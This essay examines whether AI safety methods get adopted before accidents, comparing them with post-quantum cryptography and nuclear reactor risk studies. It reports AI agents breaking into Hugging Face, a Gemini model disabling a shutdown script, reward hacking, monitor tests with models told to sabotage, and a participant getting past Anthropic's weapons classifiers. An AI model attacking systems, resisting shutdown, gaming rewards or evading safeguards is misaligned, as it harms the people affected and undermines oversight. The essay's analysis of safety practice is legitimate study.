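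A reader of the team's essay objected that nobody could have met such requirements before the greatest scientific discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. The essay itself includes a milder counterexample, in which a group at Anthropic spent a month or two exploring how a chatbot's usual personality is represented inside the model, with no precise goal, before it found something it could test. Nanda and colleagues accept that this approach can work for researchers with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, but do not recommend it to most people.

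### What surveys have asked

AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, has come close to asking them whether alignment research is premature. It quotes Stuart Russell's argument that a system will often push anything left out of its objective to extreme values, then asks how valuable it is to work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI.

The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, though not all of them saw this question. About 63 percent of those who answered it thought the work less or much less valuable than work on other problems, and about 8 percent thought it more or much more valuable. In 2022, when 738 researchers took part, the figures were about 40 and 27 percent. The samples differed, and most people invited did not reply. Still, the change came before ChatGPT's release and well before OpenAI's agents attacked anyone, so opinion can apparently change a lot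 without a major accident.

The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. A little over half called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Some may have thought it was too early, and others that nobody knew how to make progress or that enough people were already trying, but the question does not distinguish between these reasons.

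Evidence about motivation is thin. AI Impacts mostly surveys people who do not work on safety, and O'Brien and colleagues asked safety experts to judge research areas, not to describe their morale. Of the 53 experts, 52 considered at least one area both important and tractable, which is hard to reconcile with general despair. But someone can be hopeful about a field and exhausted by their job, and a survey of current researchers misses those who have left. Without good surveys of motivation or burnout, much of the evidence comes from what particular people and organisations have done.

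### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI founded a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. That December the team published its weak-to-strong experiments, in which small models supervised larger ones.

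The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that products had taken priority over safety. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported at the time that the team had never received the share of computing power it was promised.

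The lack of an accident was likely only one of several causes. The previous November, Sutskever had joined the board members who briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, which must have made it harder for him to stay. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to use its computing power elsewhere. But the team's work was easy to postpone, since its deadline was years away and no customer would notice a missed experiment.

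Leike went to Anthropic to continue similar research and was still there two years later. The lack of an immediate need may therefore have threatened the team's budget more than its leader's motivation.

### Too early, then too late

MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, was founded in 2000, long before most AI researchers took the danger seriously. For years it worked on the mathematics of idealised reasoners, hoping to understand how to make a very capable system safe in principle. In 2020 MIRI reported that its main recent line of research had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise public communication and policy over technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted governments to agree to halt development of the most advanced systems.

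Only ten years earlier, Toby Ord had advised people to leave most research on specific risks to later decades and concentrate first on helping the field grow. When a forecast changes, a problem can go from too early to work on to too late without anyone having treated it as urgent. If a research programme needs 15 years and the dangerous system is expected in 2040, the programme has to start by 2025, so a researcher in 2020 still has five years to spare. If the forecast then moves to 2030, the programme should have started by 2015, and the researcher is already five years late.

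The same problem affects plans to slow development. Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that in 2023 some people wanted to save any pause until AI was good enough to help with alignment research. He thinks that time has come. Another year would bring better AI assistants, but that will be true every year until it is too late. He does not think the last moment for a slowdown has arrived, but he expects a slowdown to take so long to arrange that people have to start before then.

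Giving up can also discourage others. A reader of Wentworth's essay wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any research resembling MIRI's was doomed. The reader thinks the broad aims of that research are still essential to any serious approach to alignment. MIRI's researchers had not succeeded and expected to have too little time left, but they had not proved that the approach cannot work. A group that used different methods or expected to have more time could reasonably continue. ARC has continued, despite Christiano's low estimate of its chances.

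### The staff letter of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace that research deliberately. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

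The sequence suggests that a survivable failure convinced people when years of argument had not. Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Alexander found this puzzling because Altman knew the literature on AI risk and should have expected something like it. Alexander increasingly accepts that most people do not believe in an obvious problem until it happens.

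However, the timing does not show that the attack caused the letter. In April, Anthropic had revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, it had called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code. The letter does not mention the attack, and its argument about automated research is much closer to Anthropic's June announcement. Axios reports that OpenAI also helped shape the wording, so the letter was not simply a protest by the company's staff.

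The signatories gave different reasons in their personal comments. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress a shock. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, his colleague Danny Sawyer thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the non-profit Evitable, guessed that many people had a general unease with several causes.

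The list of signatories also does not show whether the attack was the main reason people signed. A copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir on 28 July 2026 has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked for Anthropic and 330 for OpenAI. OpenAI's staff might have been expected to outnumber Anthropic's if the attack had been the main reason, but the companies differ in size and number of safety researchers, and the organisers may have reached some offices more easily than others.

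A better test would be how many of these people would have signed the same letter in early July, though even that would show only a willingness to sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the wording let people support preparations for a slowdown without agreeing on how bad the danger was or that a slowdown was needed yet. Signing also didn't require anyone to change jobs or research problems.

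Taleb's problem of credit affects campaigners too. Alexander congratulated Yudkowsky because pausing AI, once an eccentric cause, had become mainstream. He added that this might have happened without Yudkowsky, and that nobody would ever know whether it would have.

### Motives that do not need an accident

Many people have worked on AI safety for years without a disaster to prompt them. MIRI had existed for more than two decades before the attack on Hugging Face. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies not to punish employees who raised concerns about risk. According to Time, they noted that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Believing that the problem is important seems to have been enough to keep such people working. Alexander writes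 that Yudkowsky has imagined events like the July attack so often that they no longer affect him.

Other people join the field because the work is new. Wiblin describes mechanistic interpretability growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, without an AI accident to show that anyone needed it. Nanda and colleagues think a subject is more interesting when few people have explored it, and new models keep providing unexplored behaviour. A researcher can be the first to explain why a model does something strange, and the answer can be valuable before any catastrophe happens. In one case, the team investigated why Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model turned out to be confused by conflicting instructions, and it always complied once told that shutdown took priority. The result was small and rather reassuring, but the team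 could reach it quickly and check it.

Colleagues can also give researchers the recognition that the public does not. ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, impressed Wentworth, who met people there who were making progress on hard problems and wanted to talk to others doing the same. He thinks more events on those problems could help such people form their own community sooner.

None of these motives guarantees that the work is useful. In Wentworth's story, Carol stays in the field because her friends admire research that Wentworth considers irrelevant. The team at Google DeepMind found sparse autoencoders absorbing for most of a year. Accidents are hard to explain away, but researchers cannot rely on them when the failures they study have not happened. As a modest substitute, Nanda and colleagues suggest setting a review date before a project begins, then discussing the results with someone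 who does not work on it.

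## Protection prepared before the harm in cryptography and nuclear power

Even when researchers work on a problem long enough to find a safeguard, somebody else usually has to pay for it and install it. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002), the sociologist Everett Rogers argued that new practices spread slowly when people adopt them to avoid something unwanted later, partly because the reward is delayed. A farmer who plants better seed sees the result at harvest, as do the neighbours, but someone who buys a burglar alarm may never know whether it kept a burglar away.

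The benefit is also uncertain. *Healthy Food as a New Technology* applies Rogers's idea to diet and notes that the advantage of eating well may never come. According to *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, a study of solar panels in Finland, people adopt an innovation faster if they can try it on a small scale first. Protection against a rare disaster is hard to try this way.

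Rogers, writing about the prevention of addiction, described a tendency but did not say how long any particular safeguard would take. The case of airlines and collision-avoidance equipment fits that tendency well. Cryptography is a partial exception, because companies have begun replacing the encryption that protects the internet before anyone has a machine that can break it.

### A known attack without a machine

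When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers have to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone may be listening to. Public-key encryption makes this possible with a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the public key contains a number N, typically 617 digits long, which is the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplying the primes takes almost no time, but no known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from N in a practical amount of time. Anyone who did recover them could work out the private key.

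In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. To factor a number N, his method picks a number a and looks at the remainders when a, a², a³ and so on are divided by N. The remainders eventually repeat with some period r. If r is even, then a^(r/2) − 1 and a^(r/2) + 1 usually each share a factor with N. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so r is 4. Since 7² is 49, the two numbers are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

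For an ordinary computer, finding the period r is about as hard as finding the primes. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. It can therefore represent a huge number of powers at once and make them interfere to reveal the period. A version of this method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which also protects much of the web.

Nobody has built a quantum computer anywhere near large enough. *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026), an article that also promotes an encryption product, collects recent estimates that put the requirement between about 19,000 and 500,000 qubits. Two of the machines now in service have 98 and 120 qubits.

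In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a competition for replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Mondaq reports that the competition began with 82 algorithms and eliminated most of them over four rounds. The teams published their designs, and cryptographers around the world, including rival teams, tried to break them. In August 2024 NIST (2024) issued the first three standards. One, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. The other two are for digital signatures, which establish who sent a message or a software update.

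### Refuting a method in advance

Two of the candidates failed badly in 2022. Rainbow, a signature scheme that had reached the final round, relied on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. In February the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* that he could break the smallest version entered in the competition in that time.

In July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys. Each side kept secret a route from one elliptic curve to another, but had to publish where the route sent certain points for the exchange to work. Cryptographers had studied the underlying idea for about a decade without finding a way to exploit this extra information. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret, and broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

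Both attacks work on ordinary computers, which a replacement also has to resist. But cryptographers can also find quantum attacks without having a quantum computer, as Shor did, because they know from physics which operations one could perform. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by its Claude models, on the kind of mathematics behind two of the NIST standards. Both standards depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attack exploits extra algebraic structure that makes these lattices faster to use.

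A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), assessed the attack in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). At the sizes people use, the attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) gives the amount of computation as a number with at least 302 digits. The attack is still worrying because making the standards larger would add much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed. CIRG also thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack.

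Such tests can therefore show that a method is bad, but years without a successful attack only make cryptographers more confident that it is good. They address the remaining doubt partly with hybrids, which combine an old method and a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, tried SIKE on real connections in 2019, but only together with an elliptic-curve method. When SIKE was broken three years later, an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer still could not read that traffic. CIRG recommends hybrids, and systems that let operators replace a broken method quickly. It also advises organisations to continue the transition, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the encryption they would otherwise keep.

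### Why stolen data makes the problem urgent

A spy can record encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer can read them. The White House gave this as a reason for its executive order of June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. Waiting to protect messages therefore causes harm before such a computer exists.

The mathematician Michele Mosca put the point as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. An organisation is already late if

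x + y > z

For example, a hospital might need 10 years to replace its encryption and have records that must stay secret for 25 years. If the quantum computer arrives in 15 years, a record sent just before the replacement is finished will be readable for 20 of its 25 years. Even a record sent today will be readable for the last 10.

Signatures are different because forging one requires a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. This makes x close to zero, so an organisation can wait until the machine is y years away. Cloudflare (2026) wrote in April that if the machine is far off, upgrading signatures "does not add any value, only effort".

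Adoption has followed this difference. At the start of 2024, less than 3 percent of human traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption, and by April 2026 more than 65 percent did. Signatures have moved much more slowly. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, writes that the research organisation MITRE found products shipping with the new key exchange while signatures lag behind. NIST published standards for both on the same day, and a future quantum computer threatens both, so the gap in adoption supports Rogers's claim about delayed rewards. The comparison is imperfect, though, because signatures are also harder to replace. Replacing them requires changes to browsers, servers and the authorities that issue certificates.

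The difficulty of adoption also depended on who had to act. A few companies make most browsers, and they could switch on the new key exchange for everyone in an update. The servers behind websites have many more owners. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) found that about 10 percent of its customers' servers supported the new method in February 2026, up from less than 1 percent at the start of 2025. Cloudflare thinks the rise probably accelerated once common software libraries included the method by default, so many owners may have adopted it without deciding to.

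Replacing digital signatures became more urgent in spring 2026. Google announced a much faster quantum method for breaking elliptic-curve encryption, and the company Oratomic estimated that a machine of a certain design would need only about 10,000 qubits. Cloudflare then set 2029 as its target for replacing all vulnerable cryptography, including signatures. Engineers could see from the published estimates that the danger was getting closer, although nobody had yet forged a signature with a quantum computer.

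Governments have also set deadlines. The White House order requires the most sensitive federal systems, except national security systems, to use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that NIST will discourage the old methods after 2030 and forbid them under its standards after 2035, and that earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years. However, The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* reports that in October 2026 congressional auditors found federal agencies had not done enough to prepare, for example to identify which of their systems were vulnerable.

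On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their cryptographic upgrades immediately. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that AI companies had privately disclosed weaknesses in some encryption already in use, although the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. A US official said this discovery was different from the one Anthropic had published that week, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. So officials acted on a mathematical finding before they knew of any theft.

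### What the Reactor Safety Study calculated

Nuclear engineers also had some protection in place before the accident it was meant for. Power reactors in the United States needed a federal licence to operate. Before any commercial reactor had melted down, regulators already expected nearly every plant to have a containment building, a strong shell meant to hold radioactive material if the reactor failed.

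Regulators mostly checked designs against a few severe accidents chosen in advance, above all the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. These checks showed whether a plant could survive that break, but not how likely any accident was. In 1972 the government asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study to estimate these probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, in October 1975.

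No large commercial nuclear plant had had a meltdown, so Rasmussen's team estimated the risk by breaking the accident into parts. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leak, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The team had failure records for many pumps, valves and switches, so it could multiply the probabilities along each path.

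The results changed which accidents looked important. The study estimated the chance of a large pipe break at about one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and of a small leak at about one in 1,000. If emergency cooling failed one time in 100 in both cases, small leaks would cause a meltdown once in 100,000 years of running a reactor, and large breaks once in a million. Small leaks, routine disturbances such as the loss of a pump, and mistakes by operators and maintenance staff together contributed much more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on.

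Overall, the team estimated one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. For 100 reactors, that is one chance in 200 each year, or about 14 percent over 30 years. Most meltdowns would kill few people, because the containment would hold much of the radioactive material or the weather would carry it away from towns. The executive summary claimed that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteors to kill a thousand people in one accident.

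Critics objected that this comparison counted only early deaths and left out later cancers. They also doubted that anyone could list every path to an accident. Another problem was that one cause can disable several safety systems together. Two pumps that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000 if the failures are independent. If a tenth of the failures come from something that stops both pumps, both will fail about one time in 1,000. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had started a fire that burned cables belonging to many different safety systems.

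In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method and wanted the NRC to use it more. But the panel found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and it could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. It also considered the executive summary a poor description of the study. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

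The Lewis panel had also pointed out that regulators and researchers were giving too little attention to small leaks, routine disturbances and human error, given how much these mattered in the study. Officials could use that finding even if they rejected the study's total risk estimate, because the finding depended on comparing accidents with each other. They had made little use of it by the spring of 1979.

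### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

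The emergency pumps started automatically. But a gauge showed a high water level in one tank, and the operators, who had learned to fear overfilling the system, cut the flow. No one blocked the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactive material escaped.

The Three Mile Island accident began as a small leak that human error made much worse. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same type of valve had stuck open and operators had made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the company that had built both reactors wrote memos warning that this could happen again with worse results, but the warning did not reach the Three Mile Island operators.

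The accident suggests that the study's estimated meltdown rate was too low. If reactors had run for a combined 500 years by then, that rate would give only a 2.5 percent chance of a meltdown. However, one accident is little to go on, and Rasmussen's team had analysed two plants of different designs. The accident did show that the study had been right about which kinds of failure deserved more attention.

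After the accident, official inquiries recommended wider use of the methods, and the owners of several plants commissioned their own studies. In 1988 the NRC asked every operator to look for its plant's particular weaknesses, and nearly all of them used Rasmussen's approach. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using such analysis in all its regulatory work as far as the methods and data allowed. The techniques had improved by then, so the accident was probably not the only reason for their wider use. Still, the NRC had published Rasmussen's study more than three years before the accident and had made little use of it.

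### What AI safety research has and lacks

Two cases cannot prove which conditions lead institutions to act early, but the people replacing existing encryption have had four advantages that reactor analysts mostly lacked: a precise description of the threat, a way to test protection in advance, a common standard and a visible deadline. AI safety research has a partial description of the threat and some ways to test protection in advance, but very little in the way of common standards or visible deadlines.

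Cryptographers know exactly what Shor's method would do to RSA. AI researchers can describe some faults almost as concretely. For example, they can define reward hacking on a coding task and count how often it happens. They have nothing similar for loss of control, and the form of the July attack on Hugging Face surprised even Cotra. Cryptographers are also missing only the attacker's machine, because the encryption method they want to protect already exists and will be the same when the machine arrives. In AI, the future model may be both the attacker and the thing researchers are trying to make safe.

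This weakens the tests as well. Researchers can still show that an AI safeguard fails, as Wen and colleagues did when a method that had done well on a small model made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4. But a method that fails on today's models could work on later ones with better judgment, whereas SIKE will stay broken. A safeguard that passes is also harder to trust than an encryption method that has survived attack, because its next test will be on a different model. Methods of restricting and monitoring AI agents come closest to cryptography. A team can instruct a model to sabotage its task and see whether the monitors catch it, and anyone who finds a way past them has shown that the safeguard fails. But the test is only as good as the team's best attacker, and the team is worried about attacks from later models.

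AI has no standard equivalent to ML-KEM. NIST's framework for managing AI risks describes how an organisation should identify and handle them, but a developer cannot install it in a model and have others check that it works. NIST also could not easily run the same kind of competition for AI. The entrants for post-quantum encryption agreed on what counted as a break, while AI researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a successful safeguard against an unseen fault. They could start with known faults, as Chen and colleagues did, and invite other teams to find cases where the winning methods fail.

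Governments set deadlines for replacing encryption without knowing when a quantum computer could break it. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* cites forecasts from 2029 into the 2030s. Governments could set these deadlines because a finished replacement already existed. The arrival date of a dangerous AI system is also uncertain, but AI researchers would have to produce a finished safeguard before a similar deadline made sense. Until then, a government could set dates for preparation, such as when a developer must have an independently tested way of monitoring its agents.

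Some AI methods may spread without any of this because they are immediately useful. A developer that reduces reward hacking gets a model that writes better code, and its customers will notice. That gives the developer a reason to act now, as the theft of stored data does in cryptography. A safeguard that matters only if a model tries to take control is more like post-quantum signatures before 2026, when Cloudflare saw effort but no benefit in adopting them early.

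## Whether AI developers adopt methods that no accident has proved

AI developers have adopted some safety methods without waiting for a disaster. Training on human feedback made their models more useful almost at once, whereas classifiers that block help with weapons use computing power and also block some customers' harmless requests. If Rogers was right that people are slow to adopt protection against something that may never happen, developers should have been much more reluctant to adopt the classifiers than to train on human feedback.

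### A method that made better products

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a way to train systems on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that came closer to what they wanted. A reward model gave each clip a score, and the researchers adjusted it until its scores predicted people's choices:

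chance that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73 percent. The robot then practised to get high scores. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

OpenAI began offering language models trained in a similar way in January 2022, and ChatGPT followed in November. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning for the largest new model took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. It made the models slightly worse at some standard language tests, but OpenAI mostly corrected this by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

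A company that cared only about sales would have adopted this method too, so its success is weak evidence that developers will pay for safety. Its success does show that research done with future systems in mind can reach products within five years if customers notice the difference. But customers mainly notice helpfulness. Wentworth complained that the same training rewards mistakes the raters overlook, and customers won't ask a company to correct mistakes they can't see.

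### A safeguard that cost something

In early 2025 Anthropic's researchers published *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes a way to stop a model from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. They used a language model to generate many sample conversations from the list, then used these to train two classifiers, which are models that label text as acceptable or unacceptable. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway.

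Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a single trick that would get an early version to answer most of the forbidden questions in detail, and none found one. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. For a service with a million conversations a day, that would mean 3,800 more refusals daily. In a public challenge, one participant found a general way around the improved version.

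Anthropic began using such classifiers in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. At the time, nobody was known to have made a chemical or biological weapon with a language model's help, and the company had not established that the new model could help someone do so. Anthropic (2026) says it developed the classifiers to comply with its own safety policy and introduced the full set of protections "at reasonable costs", and that some other companies now use similar classifiers. In early 2026 its researchers described a cheaper version that refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, so using the classifiers seems to have encouraged the company to improve them.

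The classifiers are better evidence than human feedback that a developer will pay for protection before an accident. Safety may not have been the only motive, since a single attack with a weapon Claude helped make could ruin Anthropic. The commercial burden was also modest, because few paying customers ask about nerve agents and because the classifiers run alongside a finished model, so adding them need not delay the next one. A developer willing to spend a quarter more on computing may still refuse to delay a model for a year.

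### Promising the safeguard in advance

Anthropic's safety policy relied on if-then commitments, which Pistillo (2025) describes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*. A company making such commitments decides in advance which capabilities would make it too dangerous to continue without specified safeguards. If tests find one of those capabilities, the company puts the safeguards in place or stops. It therefore acts on a test result without waiting for an accident, and it sets the conditions for acting before it has a finished model that it is eager to sell.

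Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to write policies of this kind. California, New York and the European Union have since made some developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices met the Californian and European requirements. Legislators therefore also acted without an accident, although they mainly required companies to write and disclose plans.

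A promise of this kind works only as well as the test that triggers it. Pistillo collects complaints that the capability levels are vague. For example, OpenAI's policy referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with certain weapons, and two honest observers could disagree about whether a model provides it. He proposes that standards bodies divide each dangerous capability into smaller skills that a model must have first. For instance, a model could hardly deceive its testers if it could not tell when it was being tested. Developers could get an earlier warning by testing for these skills separately, but someone would first have to identify them.

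### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

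The pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could also rewrite the requirements. In May 2025, the month it introduced the classifiers, it stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from employees stealing the model.

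In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will keep the classifiers and its existing security, but protection against theft by governments is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promises to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

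Anthropic gave two main reasons. It had expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

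The other reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and the rest continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable governments "currently not possible".

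It still promises to delay a highly capable model while it has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the policy, but accepts that people could easily have thought it was binding itself. A reader of his post quoted an earlier description of if-then commitments, which said developers would delay a model if necessary and made no exception there for competitors. In a comment repeated under *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

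Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a worrying report would get as much attention. They still came to view the new version fairly favourably. Under the old one, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting this would have been expensive. They think it is better for the company to be honest about its commitments than to retain one it would not follow in practice.

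They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If that view was reasonable, the pledge never gave much assurance that the company would adopt the most demanding safeguards. The same policy did lead Anthropic to build the classifiers, a burden it could bear without other developers doing the same. If-then commitments may therefore work well for moderately demanding safeguards but fail for those that would put a developer far behind its competitors.

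### How much proof to demand

Anthropic's trouble with biological tests is an example of what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". A large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published the report in January 2025. The dilemma is that governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, a danger may arrive before society is ready for it.

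How much evidence is enough to justify a safeguard depends on what it costs and how much damage it might prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and has a 5 percent chance of preventing $1 billion of damage. The expected benefit is $50 million, so the safeguard is worth buying even though the danger is probably not real. Under a rule requiring proof first, no one could buy it. If the chance is only 0.5 percent, the expected benefit falls to $5 million and the safeguard is not worth its cost. Wildavsky's warning about guarding against endless imagined dangers applies to cases like that one. For AI, people often disagree about the probability by more than a factor of ten, so this calculation may not settle whether a safeguard is worth buying.

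In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that evidence is valuable, but that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that have already happened are easier to document than those that have not, and companies hold much of the relevant information. The three researchers also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

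One recommendation is that governments begin with rules that produce evidence. These could require developers to register their models, report incidents and let independent experts assess the risks. Such rules are useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small, but they do not settle how bad the findings must be before a developer has to pay for an expensive safeguard. The history of tobacco does not show that everyone who asks for more evidence about AI is acting in bad faith.

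Uncertainty can also prevent cooperation between people who agree about the goal. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a shared climate disaster. When they don't know how much they need to contribute, they expect one another to give less and give less themselves, even though they understand the stakes and would all prefer to cooperate. AI developers may likewise cooperate less when they don't know at what point AI becomes dangerous.

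A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have a history of using such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. Under that approach, Anthropic's ambiguous biology results would count against release unless the company could show that its safeguards were sufficient. It is hard to decide what would make a safety case convincing when the system has no track record and the feared accident has never happened.

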